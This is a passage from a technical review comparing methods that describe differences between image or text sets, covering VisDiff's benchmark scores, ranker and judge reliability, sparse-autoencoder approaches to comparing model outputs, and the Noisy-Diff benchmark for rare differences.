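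| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-1.5 on images | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | Vicuna-1.5 on captions | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | None | 0.54 / 0.68 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The caption-based proposer beats LLaVA-1.5 and the feature-based proposer "by a large margin across all subsets", as Dunlap and colleagues write, but their claim does not hold against GPT-4V. On Acc@1, GPT-4V leads on the ImageNet pairs and the easy tier, ties on the medium tier and trails only on the hard tier. Averaged over all 187 pairs, GPT-4V has the higher Acc@1 (0.78 against 0.75) and the caption-based proposer has the higher Acc@5 (0.90 against 0.88). The researchers chose captions for the final VisDiff system because they did best on the hard tier and cost less.

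GPT-4V's weakness on hard pairs may come from putting forty pictures in one grid image, which leaves few pixels for each. Telling matte lipstick from glossy depends on fine detail much more than telling dogs from cats does.

The human annotators' 76% match rate falls between VisDiff's two overall scores, though the comparison is loose, partly because the annotators' matches did not allow half marks.

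### What the ranker adds

On the hard tier, ranking with CLIP raised Acc@1 from 0.54 to 0.61 and Acc@5 from 0.68 to 0.80. The larger gain in Acc@5 makes sense because the ranker can move up low-listed candidates from all three rounds.

The other two rankers lowered accuracy. Acc@1 on hard pairs was 0.38 with LLaVA-1.5 as the ranker and 0.31 with Vicuna-1.5, both well below the 0.54 that the same kind of proposer achieved with no ranker. In SynD5, the comparison without a ranker picked a candidate at random. Here it presumably kept the order in which GPT-4 wrote the candidates, and GPT-4 probably tends to list the best candidates first.

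Dunlap and colleagues credit CLIP's success to its continuous scores. A model that must answer yes or no might say that "sushi with salmon" fits pictures of both salmon and tuna sushi, which leaves no gap between the two sets. CLIP can score the salmon pictures slightly higher, and with 100 images in each set, a slight difference is enough to separate them. Using AUROC matters less, since ranking by the difference between the sets' average CLIP scores gave almost the same Acc@1 on hard pairs (0.60, reported in the supplement). But the three rankers use different models, so CLIP may also be better at recognising what is in a picture.

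CLIP also needs less computation. With 30 candidates and 200 images, it processes each of the 230 items once and then compares vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 would have to answer 6,000 questions.

CLIP can give high scores to descriptions that are too narrow, which loses VisDiff marks even on easy pairs. For birds and aeroplanes in the sky, the top description was "images of seagulls in flight", which had an AUROC of 0.99 but got only half a mark because it was too narrow. For vintage and modern cars, it was "woman driving vintage cars", with an AUROC of 0.98. A ranker that measured the gap accurately would put "birds in flight" above the seagull description, because it is true of far more of set A.

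Dunlap and colleagues blame outliers in the CLIP scores. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so one odd image among 100 can move it by at most 0.01, which might decide a near tie. A simpler explanation is that a false description can still fit the images in A better than those in B. A photograph of a pigeon looks more like "seagulls in flight" than a photograph of an aeroplane does, so CLIP gives it the higher score. AUROC measures how well a phrase separates the sets, not whether it is true of the images in A. VisDiff's Acc@5 of 0.99 on easy pairs suggests that a better description was usually among the top five.

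### Captions and language models

Changing the captions affected accuracy on hard pairs more than changing the language model did. LLaVA-1.5 writes captions averaging about 391 characters, compared with 41 for BLIP-2. Switching from BLIP-2 to LLaVA-1.5 captions raised Acc@1 from 0.78 to 0.84 on the ImageNet pairs but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.51 on the hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues call the overall performance similar and suggest that short captions may help by being concise.

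Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered Acc@1 by 0.07 on easy pairs and 0.08 on medium ones, but only from 0.61 to 0.60 on hard ones. The small drop on hard pairs is surprising if that tier tests reasoning, as Dunlap and colleagues say it does. Failures there may usually occur because the captions omit the difference, for example by mentioning cupcakes but not buttercream, which a stronger language model can't fix.

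GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures, even though it was prompted not to. For two styles of bonsai tree, VisDiff's top answer was "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which scored 0.

### Why subtracting features fails on medium pairs

The feature-based proposer has the most uneven scores in the table. Its Acc@1 is 0.68 on the ImageNet pairs but only 0.13 on medium pairs. LLaVA-1.5's image-based proposer scores 0.27 on the ImageNet pairs.

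Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to what remains after the subtraction. In the origami pair, both sets show the same classes of animals and objects, so these largely cancel out and leave something close to "origami", which BLIP-2's language model can put into words. In most of the 37 ImageNet pairs, too, only one set has a distinctive feature.

Subtracting sedans from SUVs removes what the two have in common, such as being cars on a road. The resulting vector is unlike that of any photograph, so there is no obvious way for the language model to put it into words. Easy pairs, such as dogs and cats, are subtracted in the same way but still score 0.48, perhaps because broad categories have less in common, so subtraction removes less of what identifies a dog.

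Truetsch and colleagues repeated the comparison on their traffic images with Qwen3-VL, a much newer model. The feature-based proposer was still far behind:

| Proposer (Acc@1) | Web-search pairs | Pairs from human annotations | Pairs selected by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Caption-based | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Feature-based | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The last column supports the explanation. In the CLIP-selected pairs, set B is a random sample of the same kind of object, so only set A has a distinguishing property. The feature-based proposer scored higher on these pairs than on the web-search pairs, while the other two scored lower.

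### How precise the scores are

VisDiff scored 0.61 on the hard tier and GPT-4V scored 0.57, and this lead was one of the reasons for choosing captions. The lead is equivalent to full marks on two of the 50 pairs.

The standard error indicates how much a score would vary if the researchers had tested 50 other pairs of the same kind. For marks between 0 and 1 that average p over n pairs, it is at most about

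√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is the value when every mark is either 0 or 1. For VisDiff on the hard tier this gives √(0.61 × 0.39/50) ≈ 0.07, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.75. Half marks make the interval somewhat narrower. If two different sets of 50 pairs had produced the scores of 0.61 and 0.57, the standard error of the difference would be up to about 0.10, more than twice the difference itself.

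Scores also vary between runs because each run draws new images. In another experiment, VisDiff scored 0.63 on the same 50 hard pairs, a change of 0.02, which is half of its lead over GPT-4V.

However, both systems were tested on the same pairs, so a paired comparison would be more informative. This means subtracting one system's score from the other's on each pair and checking whether the differences mostly favour one system. Poor search results for a pair lower both scores, so they have little effect on the difference.

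The averages alone don't show whether the gain from adding CLIP as the ranker could easily have occurred by chance. The average score on hard pairs rose from 0.54 to 0.61, a total of 3.5 points across the pairs. If the ranker gained half a point on seven pairs and lost nothing on the others, all seven changes would go the same way only 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷), assuming gains and losses were equally likely. If it instead gained half a point on 12 pairs and lost half a point on five, the total would be the same, but an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance 14% of the time.

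A paired comparison with GPT-4V probably wouldn't show which system is better. The strongest evidence a two-point lead could provide is four pairs won by half a mark and none lost, and a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Dunlap and colleagues released their experimental outputs, so someone could check.

The large differences in the table don't need a paired comparison. VisDiff beats LLaVA-1.5's image-based proposer by 16.5 points on hard pairs, which is about 3.5 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison.

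Another reason to treat 0.61 as slightly high is that Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiffBench both to choose the design and to report its performance. They tested different numbers of rounds and sample sizes on the 50 hard pairs, and found that more than 20 captions per set lowered accuracy and that more than three rounds added little. The best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, and they had no separate pairs to check it on.

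### How reliable the judge is

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Dunlap and colleagues had four people mark 200 proposed descriptions and compared their average marks with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.80. Their supplement gives the same figure for other automatic scores:

| Scoring method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 |
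| BERTScore | 0.27 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.14 |

BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share, which works badly for short phrases. "Horse racing events" is a good answer where the reference is "people riding racing horses", but the two share only the word "racing". The ROUGE scores also count shared words but don't require runs of four. BERTScore did worse than either, which is consistent with how poorly it separated good answers from related ones in D3.

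A judge that was consistently too generous could still have a correlation of 0.80, so this figure doesn't show that GPT-4's marks are at the right level. Truetsch and colleagues give a more direct measure for a different judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One of their annotators marked over 1,000 VisDiffBench descriptions by the same rules as the model. The two gave the same mark 80.3% of the time, and the average error was 0.104.

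Those two figures indicate how large the mistakes were. If every disagreement (19.7% of marks) had been by half a point, the average error would have been 0.099. The actual average is only slightly higher, so about 1% of the marks were wrong by a full point and nearly all the other disagreements were by half a point.

GPT-4 sometimes scores answers wrongly. When one set showed green apples in a basket and the other red apples in a basket, VisDiff answered "green apples" and GPT-4 gave it 0.5. Dunlap and colleagues say it deserved 1. GPT-4 may have followed its instructions too literally, since "green apples" is broader than "green apples in a basket", but the basket is in both sets, so it isn't part of the difference. GPT-4 was less strict with "penguins standing together", which it gave a full mark although the reference was "penguins in the snow".

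Errors like these partly cancel out in Acc@1 but less so in Acc@5, which counts only the highest of five marks, so a mark that is too high is more likely to count than one that is too low. If a judge gives an undeserved half mark to 5% of wrong descriptions, and its errors are independent, a list of five wrong descriptions has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one. Some of the rise from Acc@1 to Acc@5 could therefore come from the judge having more chances to give a mark that is too high.

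### GPT-4 as author, proposer and judge

GPT-4 wrote the 150 pairs of sentences in PairedImageSets, proposed VisDiff's answers and graded them, which could raise VisDiff's scores. The reference descriptions use GPT-4's phrasing, which a GPT-4 proposer may be more likely to reproduce. A model may also give higher grades to wording like its own. And the pairs cover only differences that GPT-4 generated, which may be the ones it is best at detecting.

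The human checks partly address this concern. Annotators accepted 96% of the reference descriptions, so GPT-4 did not add many false answers to the benchmark. Its agreement with human markers shows that its marks are not arbitrary. But Dunlap and colleagues report a single correlation for all 200 descriptions. To detect favouritism, they would have to compare GPT-4's marks with people's separately for descriptions written by GPT-4 and those written by other models. The annotators also could not notice what was missing from the benchmark, because they saw only the pairs in it.

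The test with GPT-3.5 offers weak evidence that GPT-4 gained an advantage from writing the references for PairedImageSets. GPT-4 was the better proposer on all three tiers of that dataset, but on the ImageNet pairs, where the references are category names, GPT-3.5 scored 0.85 and GPT-4 scored 0.78. The differences are a few points in each column, and GPT-4's lead on hard pairs was only half a point.

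The comparison of rankers is more reliable. GPT-4 proposed the candidates in all those rows, so any bias towards GPT-4's wording should affect them about equally. Comparisons between GPT-4 or GPT-4V and proposers from other developers are the most likely to be distorted, though a bias in marking is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.61 against 0.28.

### Scores since 2023

The first newer scores came in March 2025 from *ImageSet2Text*, which describes each set separately by asking questions about ten random images at a time. It uses CLIP to check each answer against the whole set and keeps only answers that hold for at least 80% of the images. VisDiff's proposer and ranker then work from the two summaries instead of captions.

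| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff (2023) | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| *ImageSet2Text* (2025) | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.82 |

The newer system scores at least as well as the older one everywhere, but its overall gain in Acc@1 is 4.5 points on 150 pairs. The 80% rule also suits this benchmark, because the planted difference should appear in most of set A's images. Under that rule, a difference found in a third of the images would never appear in the summary.

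Scores on a small sample can be misleading. In the same project, the researchers compared four versions of their system on 15 random pairs, five from each tier. The versions scored 0.67, 0.77, 0.90 and 0.67 on Acc@1. The researchers kept the one that scored 0.90, but it averaged 0.78 on all 150 pairs.

*CCDiff* (Bisht, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed large language models from the search for differences. It starts with a pool of candidate concepts, either from a vocabulary for the field or from a lightweight captioning model, and filters it into a separate pool for each set. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique that normally finds the combinations of measurements in two datasets that vary together most closely. CCDiff instead finds the combinations with the lowest correlation, because these should correspond to what is specific to one set. The final ranking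 also depends on how well a concept represents its own set, so that a rare one doesn't come first.

Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff runs more than twice as fast as earlier methods, uses no language-model tokens, and matches or exceeds earlier language-model-based systems on VisDiffBench. On the hard tier, "matches" could cover a wide range, since scores of 0.55 and 0.67 would both be within one standard error of VisDiff's. If the candidates come from a ready-made vocabulary that happens to include the right answers, the test becomes closer to multiple choice, as it was for GSCLIP on MetaShift.

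Truetsch and colleagues updated VisDiff's design with 2025 models but ran it on their own traffic images. The updated system's Acc@1 on the three web-search tiers was 0.84, 0.75 and 0.59, close to VisDiff's 0.88, 0.75 and 0.61. The pairs are different, and all of the new ones compare objects of the same category, so the similar scores don't mean that two years of progress made no difference. A more useful result is that captions no longer have a clear advantage over images. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to newer models accepting many separate images, which removes the need to shrink 40 pictures into a grid. Captions were a reasonable choice for VisDiff in 2023, but that choice is not much of a guide to building a system now.

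The 2023 scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do. VisDiff used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and *ImageSet2Text* used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models are far better at reading fine detail in images and would very likely beat both on the pairs where the captions were the problem.

VisDiffBench has limited room to show such an improvement. VisDiff's Acc@5 was already within half a point of the maximum on easy pairs and only ten points below it on hard ones. Some of those ten points may be impossible to gain legitimately, because the hard tier includes pairs that look the same and pairs whose reference description fits both sets. For a perfect score on that tier, a system would have to distinguish a glass of Merlot from a glass of Cabernet Sauvignon, most likely by reading a label in the picture or recalling the answer from training. A recent model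 may have seen the answers, since the supplement lists them for all 150 pairs.

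## Changed tones and film genres: testing sparse autoencoders on known text differences

VisDiff can find a difference only if GPT-4 proposes it from a few samples. The text method of Jiang and colleagues instead takes its candidate differences from a fixed list of labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder labels a text

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, x. Single numbers in this list rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a longer one, a, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

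a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights (W and b) so that the rebuilt list x̂ is as close as possible to x and nearly all the entries of a stay at zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model names each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

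Jiang and colleagues ran the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and used an existing autoencoder from the company Goodfire. A text gets a label if the label's feature is active on at least one of the text's tokens. The label's gap is then the difference between its frequencies in the two sets, as long as the label describes its feature accurately.

That condition often fails to some degree. In feature absorption, a general feature can stay inactive on some texts because a more specific one activates instead, so the general feature's measured frequency is too low. A text with one active token also counts the same as a text with a hundred, which hides differences in how much of each text activates the feature.

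The list of labelled features is also incomplete, covering only 61,521 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. Someone checking a model for harmful answers would most want those features.

### Tones and genres

In the first test, the planted difference is tone. Set A contains chatbot answers in a particular tone, such as casual or sarcastic, and set B contains ordinary answers. The second test uses film descriptions that already had genre labels. Set A contains descriptions from one genre, and set B contains 500 random descriptions from outside it.

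The paper gives two accounts of how the tones were made. In one, GPT-4o rewrote 500 existing answers in 13 tones. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new answers to 500 prompts under different instructions, with 14 tones plus a neutral baseline. The difference matters because a rewritten answer should keep its content, while a new answer from a "radical conspiracy theorist assistant" will also make different claims.

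GPT-5 compared the top five labels with the reference description. It gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for no relation. These examples paraphrase the label with the largest frequency difference in each case:

| Mark | Tone | Genre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual: slang and an informal way of speaking | Action: confrontations and plot turns typical of action films |
| 0.5 | Organized: moving between questions and answers in teaching material | Romance: stories about whether two people will get together |
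| 0 | Imaginative: groups gathering to share stories, often in mysterious settings | Musical: constructing or developing a creative scenario |

The half mark for "organized" looks too low. If the second account is right, the instruction for that tone was "Structure your responses as a FAQ", with each question followed by a short answer. The autoencoder's label, about moving between questions and answers, describes this better than "organized" does, so the autoencoder lost half a mark because the reference description was vague.

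### What the averages mean

The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how five labels become one score, but the judge's prompt says that if an answer contains several items separated by commas, GPT-5 should use the closest match. The scores are therefore almost certainly best-of-five, which makes them comparable with Acc@5 on VisDiffBench and not with Acc@1. (The researchers also sampled the judge five times, presumably to average out its inconsistencies. That is a separate five.)

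The judge was lenient as well. A worked example in its prompt counts "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as the same, while the prompt for SynD5's judge counts that pair as only related. Another example counts the Korean language and "archaic and poetic diction" as related. A half mark is therefore not hard to get when there are five labels to choose from.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave both sets to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence describing the top difference. This simple baseline scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres. The difference on tones is about a quarter of a mark on one of the 13, which is too small to matter. On genres the baseline was clearly ahead, even though it had one attempt and the autoencoder had five. GPT-5 may have favoured its own wording when it marked these answers, but these results still give no reason to prefer the autoencoder for this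 kind of problem. The paper's main text reports only the autoencoder's scores, and the baseline's are in an appendix.

These differences are fairly easy to find, since nearly every text in set A should show the tone or belong to the genre, but the choice of dictionary still affects the results. Two autoencoders built on Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model, did notably worse on both tests. Of those two, the one with about 65,000 features beat the one with about 16,000.

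### Odd combinations hidden among 990 texts

The autoencoder did much better on a harder test. Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The hidden texts combined properties that rarely go together, and the task was to find the combination. It was either Croatian with lots of emojis, the rules of baseball in slang, or conservative economic opinions in an academic tone.

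This task differs from comparing two sets because there is only one set, and neither property has to be unusually common in it. If somebody had separated the ten Croatian texts from the other 990, "Croatian with emojis" would have a gap close to 1, and any system should find it. Without that split, the method has to search the pairs formed by 61,521 labels, about 1.9 billion in all.

To rank the pairs, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two labels occur together than they would by chance:

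NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −ln P(i, j).

NPMI is 0 for independent labels and 1 for labels that only occur together. Suppose ten of the 1,000 texts are in Croatian and the same ten are the only ones with emojis. All three probabilities are 0.01, so NPMI is ln 100 / ln 100 = 1. If another 40 texts contain emojis, P(j) rises to 0.05 and NPMI falls to ln 20 / ln 100 ≈ 0.65. The measure therefore works best when both properties are rare elsewhere in the collection. The researchers also discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because these would be expected to occur together.

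The autoencoder method recovered the hidden combinations. A language model that read the same texts and listed up to ten correlations found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. Jiang and colleagues then repeated the test with 10,000 texts, giving the language model ten batches of 1,000. The table shows how many of the ten batches led it to each combination:

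| Hidden combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1%, each batch contained about ten Croatian texts full of emojis, but the model missed the connection in nine out of ten batches.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the language model, though. It could name only ten correlations per batch, while the autoencoder method counted as successful if a relevant pair appeared anywhere among its candidates. The researchers knew what to look for and identified relevant pairs by keyword, so a label mentioning "russian" or "slavic" counted for Croatian. A user who didn't know would have to read through the candidates. The method also can't find concepts that the autoencoder has no features for. The smaller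 Gemma autoencoder recovered none of the combinations, probably because it often had no suitable feature. For instance, none of its labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic".

The best evidence that this is useful outside a planted test comes from the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. In 10,000 examples, Jiang and colleagues found that features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many maths answers ended with the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find this pattern. The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and confirmed that it had learned the habit. Problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase, even in some coding questions. As with the spam hyperlinks in D3, an experiment on the model was needed to show that a correlation in the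 data had affected its behaviour.

### Comparing models without an answer key

Differences between real models have no reference descriptions. Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models and looked for what distinguished one model's answers from the others'. They relabelled the 200 features with the largest frequency differences, and a language model condensed these into at most ten descriptions. A language-model judge then checked the answers one at a time to measure the difference in how often each description applied, which they call the judge-verified frequency difference.

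With 1,000 answers per model, chance alone can produce a gap of 1 percentage point, the threshold for a valid description. If a description is true of 10% of both models' answers, and the two models' answers are independent, the measured gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The description would then pass roughly one time in five even though the models don't differ on it.

The researchers built two baselines in which a language model lists differences prompt by prompt. One baseline then summarises the lists and the other clusters them. The table gives the largest gap each method found for three models, measured against whichever of nine other models showed the behaviour most.

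| Model | Autoencoder | Clustering baseline | Summarising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help or interaction, +46.3 | Invites further interaction, +46.1 | Anticipates needs or offers to refine the answer, +17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables, +38.1 | Uses tables, +34.6 | Has summary sections, +16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with an eager "Of course!" or similar, +50.9 | Opens with engaging or appreciative remarks, +13.1 | Uses extended analogies, +7.6 |

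The autoencoder's advantage is clearest in the Gemini row. Both it and the clustering baseline described how the answers begin, but the autoencoder's description was more precise and had a gap almost four times as large.

In the other two rows, the clustering baseline's best finding was essentially the same as the autoencoder's. Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise the average gap per description, on which the autoencoder looks much better. For Grok-4, the autoencoder's four valid descriptions average 33 points and the clustering baseline's five average 15. But adding smaller findings that are also true lowers a method's average. Repeating a large finding can also raise it. The autoencoder's second description of Grok-4, that it asks for more context, has a gap of 45.6 and overlaps heavily with the first.

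### Five criteria in place of one

Kempf and colleagues wanted to separate qualities that a single number mixes together. Besides frequency and accuracy, which together determine the gap, they measured three things:

- Interestingness: how much a finding would matter to a researcher or developer if true, from 1 to 5.
- Abstraction level: whether it concerns single words and symbols (1) or the model's general behaviour (5).
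- Acceptance rate: the share of a method's descriptions that the judge confirms on the data that produced them.

The researchers averaged three language models' ratings of the first two. They measured frequency and accuracy on 500 prompts that neither method had used.

Their comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows why frequency and accuracy are worth separating. "Uses tables" applied to 11.4% of prompts and pointed to the newer version 96.5% of the time, for a gap of about 0.11. "Uses clear formatting, headings, and distinct sections" applied to 87.4% of prompts but was right only 70% of the time, for a gap of 0.35. The second has the larger gap, but the first is easier to act on. It is also easy to check. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

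The interestingness ratings are less convincing. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored 2.67, while one about the model using more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions scored 4.33. Most people auditing the model would surely care more about the first, so the raters seem to have rewarded odd detail.

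Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five criteria counts missed differences. Their model with a hidden assumption that users are female shows that counting them would be hard even when the difference is planted. The model had learned the assumption, which appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of their 1,000 ordinary prompts gave it much chance to appear, and even on those, the trained model assumed a female user no more often than the original did. The planted difference therefore did not describe the texts that the methods had to compare.

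### Why the two papers disagree

Jiang and colleagues conclude that autoencoders find bigger differences than language models do, at lower cost, but Kempf and colleagues conclude that a simple language-model method does about as well as autoencoders and describes behaviour at a more useful level.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Three of one model with nine others, three of two versions | Three, each of two models or versions |
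| Autoencoder method | Reads answers only, at most 10 descriptions | Reads prompts and answers, 40 descriptions |
| Clustering of differences | Always ten clusters | Number of clusters depends on the data; unclear ones dropped |
| Judge | Reads one answer at a time | Compares two answers |
| Result | Autoencoder finds larger gaps | Similar frequency and accuracy; language model more abstract |

The two sets of results conflict much less when the same kind of comparison is considered. Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for the autoencoder in picking out one model from ten. When they compared only two versions, its descriptions were valid about as often as the baselines' and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. Kempf and colleagues tested only the simpler, two-version case. Their result also agrees with the tone and genre tests, where a single sentence from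 GPT-5 matched or beat the autoencoder.

Kempf and colleagues also improved the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had forced every difference into one of ten clusters, which can group unrelated observations together and produce vague descriptions. The newer method dropped any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

The choice of judge determines which differences can count, much like the choice between CA and the gap in D3. For example, the model with risky financial advice gave answers averaging 68 tokens, against 496 for the original, and only the language-model method reported this difference in length. It is easy to detect when a judge compares both answers, but harder when the judge sees only one and has to decide what counts as short.

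The two papers use different criteria for a good finding. By Jiang and colleagues' measure, the autoencoder did much better on the risky-advice model, where its best description of the harm had a gap of about 0.16, compared with 0.034 for the language model's. But the autoencoder's description covered advice that is "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful, or goes against common best practices", which includes a lot of merely bad advice, while the language model's description was plainly about unethical or dangerous advice.

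*Position* (2025) argues that the advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can list concepts nobody had thought to look for, which simpler methods are less equipped to do. Kempf and colleagues' results count against this as a general claim, because their language-model method also had to find differences that nobody had specified. The claim is better supported for hidden combinations, where there are billions of pairs to check and a language model reading the texts overlooks most of the rare ones.

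Kempf and colleagues did not compare token use, so the earlier paper's claim that the autoencoder needs fewer tokens still stands. In that paper, comparing three models with the others took 3.5 million tokens with the autoencoder and 25 to 28 million with the baselines, largely because the autoencoder can reuse its labels for each answer. For a single pair of models, the autoencoder reduced token use by only about half.

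## Impure sets and Noisy-Diff: differences that only some images show

In most of the planted pairs described so far, nearly every item in set A shows the difference. This is rare in real collections, so Dunlap and colleagues also tested VisDiff on mixed sets, which they made by swapping images between A and B in the 50 hard pairs of VisDiffBench.

### Swapping images

Suppose a description is true of every image in A and none in B. Swapping a fraction q of the images leaves it true of 1 − q of A and q of B, so

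gap = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

Purity is this number written as a percentage. At 40% purity, q is 0.3, so in the sushi pair A would be 70% salmon and 30% tuna, and B would be the reverse.

VisDiff's Acc@1 fell from 63% at full purity to 49% at 40% purity. At 0% purity it was close to zero, which is correct because the two sets then have the same make-up and VisDiff's significance test should reject nearly every candidate. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that VisDiff is robust to noisy data.

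Swapping is mild noise, though, because the difference stays common in A. At 40% purity, a sample of 20 images from A contains on average 14 of salmon and six of tuna, and a sample from B contains the reverse. A proposer can still notice this imbalance.

Swapping also doesn't change which description is best. It multiplies every description's gap by 1 − 2q and, on average, does the same to the distance between its AUROC and 0.5. At 40% purity, a description with an AUROC of 0.9 drops to 0.66 and one with 0.8 drops to 0.62. The ranker should still put them in the right order, unless chance variation is larger than the reduced margin between them.

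### Why rare differences are harder

If 1% of set A has some property and nothing in B does, a sample of 20 images from A includes at least one such image 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), and three rounds of 20 do so 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). But one odd image doesn't look like a pattern, and the chance that any of the three rounds includes two or more is only about 5%. A proposer would need about 300 images from A for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

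Some important differences are far rarer than this. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles labelled in nuImages, a collection of driving footage, are ambulances. A proposer would need to sample about 56,000 vehicles to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one ambulance.

The ranker can fail too, even with the right description. With 10,000 images in each set, an accurate yes-or-no check would find the 1% property in 100 images from A and none from B, which would practically never happen by chance. But if the description scores all the other images alike, its AUROC is only 0.505. Chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.004 with sets of this size, so a description of a slight accidental difference in lighting could easily rank higher.

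Truetsch and colleagues tested rare differences by diluting the sets instead of swapping images. They added images from a third set to both A and B, and defined concentration as the share of original images in each diluted set. At a concentration of 0.4, a perfect description has a gap of 0.4, the same as at 40% purity, but it is true of 40% of A and none of B. They ran this test on 39 pairs that had enough extra images to reach concentrations below 0.001.

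Accuracy stayed stable down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then fell rapidly. None of the systems could reliably describe the differences at very low concentrations. The single-pass approach got worse much faster than the two-stage systems.

The same approach did surprisingly well on swapped sets. At 0% purity, where the two sets were statistically identical, it still named the planted difference for 35% of the pairs. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the model could still make out the two original groups inside the mixture. An auditor would call this a false alarm, so a good score on very impure sets can be a bad sign. The researchers consider dilution the better test because it seems harder to cheat.

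### How Noisy-Diff plants a rare difference

Noisy-Diff, which Flora and colleagues introduced together with their system LatentDiff, makes rare differences from photographs that already have object labels. The main version uses COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. To build a pair, the researchers choose a parent object, such as a dog, and two other objects, such as a surfboard and a motorcycle. The construction then has four steps:

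1. Take all the photographs that contain a dog.
2. Remove any that contain both a surfboard and a motorcycle.
3. Divide the photographs that contain neither between sets A and B, with no overlap.
4. Add the photographs of dogs with surfboards to A and those of dogs with motorcycles to B.

Each pair has two reference descriptions, one for what A has and B lacks ("surfboard") and one for the reverse ("motorcycle"). The dogs in both sets appear in many other settings, which act as distractors.

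The researchers used six parents (bicycle, backpack, cat, dog, TV and motorcycle) and required at least 100 photographs of the parent with each added object. Using all eligible combinations gives 1,826 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because they reuse 146 combinations of a parent and one added object.

Flora and colleagues say that the added object appears in roughly 5% to 50% of the parent's photographs, with bananas often at the low end and people at the high end. The share within a set is higher because only the plain photographs are split between the two sets. For example, if 100 of 2,000 dog photographs (5%) also show a banana and another 100 show a horse, the remaining 1,800 are split evenly. A then has 100 photographs with a banana and 900 plain ones, so 10% of its photographs show a banana.

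If 10% of the images contain bananas, a sample of 20 includes at least one banana 88% of the time, and three rounds of sampling would all miss bananas only about once in 500 attempts. VisDiff's samples should therefore nearly always include an example in the COCO version. If VisDiff still fails, it probably either failed to detect a pattern in the few examples or ranked the right description too low.

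The second version is much closer to the 1% case. Flora and colleagues split the ImageNet training set into two halves of about 650,000 images each and removed a different category from each half. Single ImageNet classes are too small for this, so the researchers merged related ones into about 100 broader groups, such as dogs, buildings and clothing. The planted difference covers 6,500 to 30,000 images, or 1% to 4.6% of one side. (The abstract mentions differences in less than 1% of images, but these figures don't go that low.) There is also no parent object, so the rest of each half can show anything in ImageNet.

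### How LatentDiff works

LatentDiff starts by running every image through CLIP once and storing the resulting vectors. It then uses the stored vectors in two separate ways.

The first uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each vector into features, much as Jiang and colleagues do for text. LatentDiff keeps the half of the features that respond most consistently to a single concept. It also drops the 10% that are most active across both sets, since these tend to represent what the sets share, such as dogs.

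For each remaining feature, LatentDiff compares the distribution of activations in A, call it P, with the distribution in B, Q. It measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

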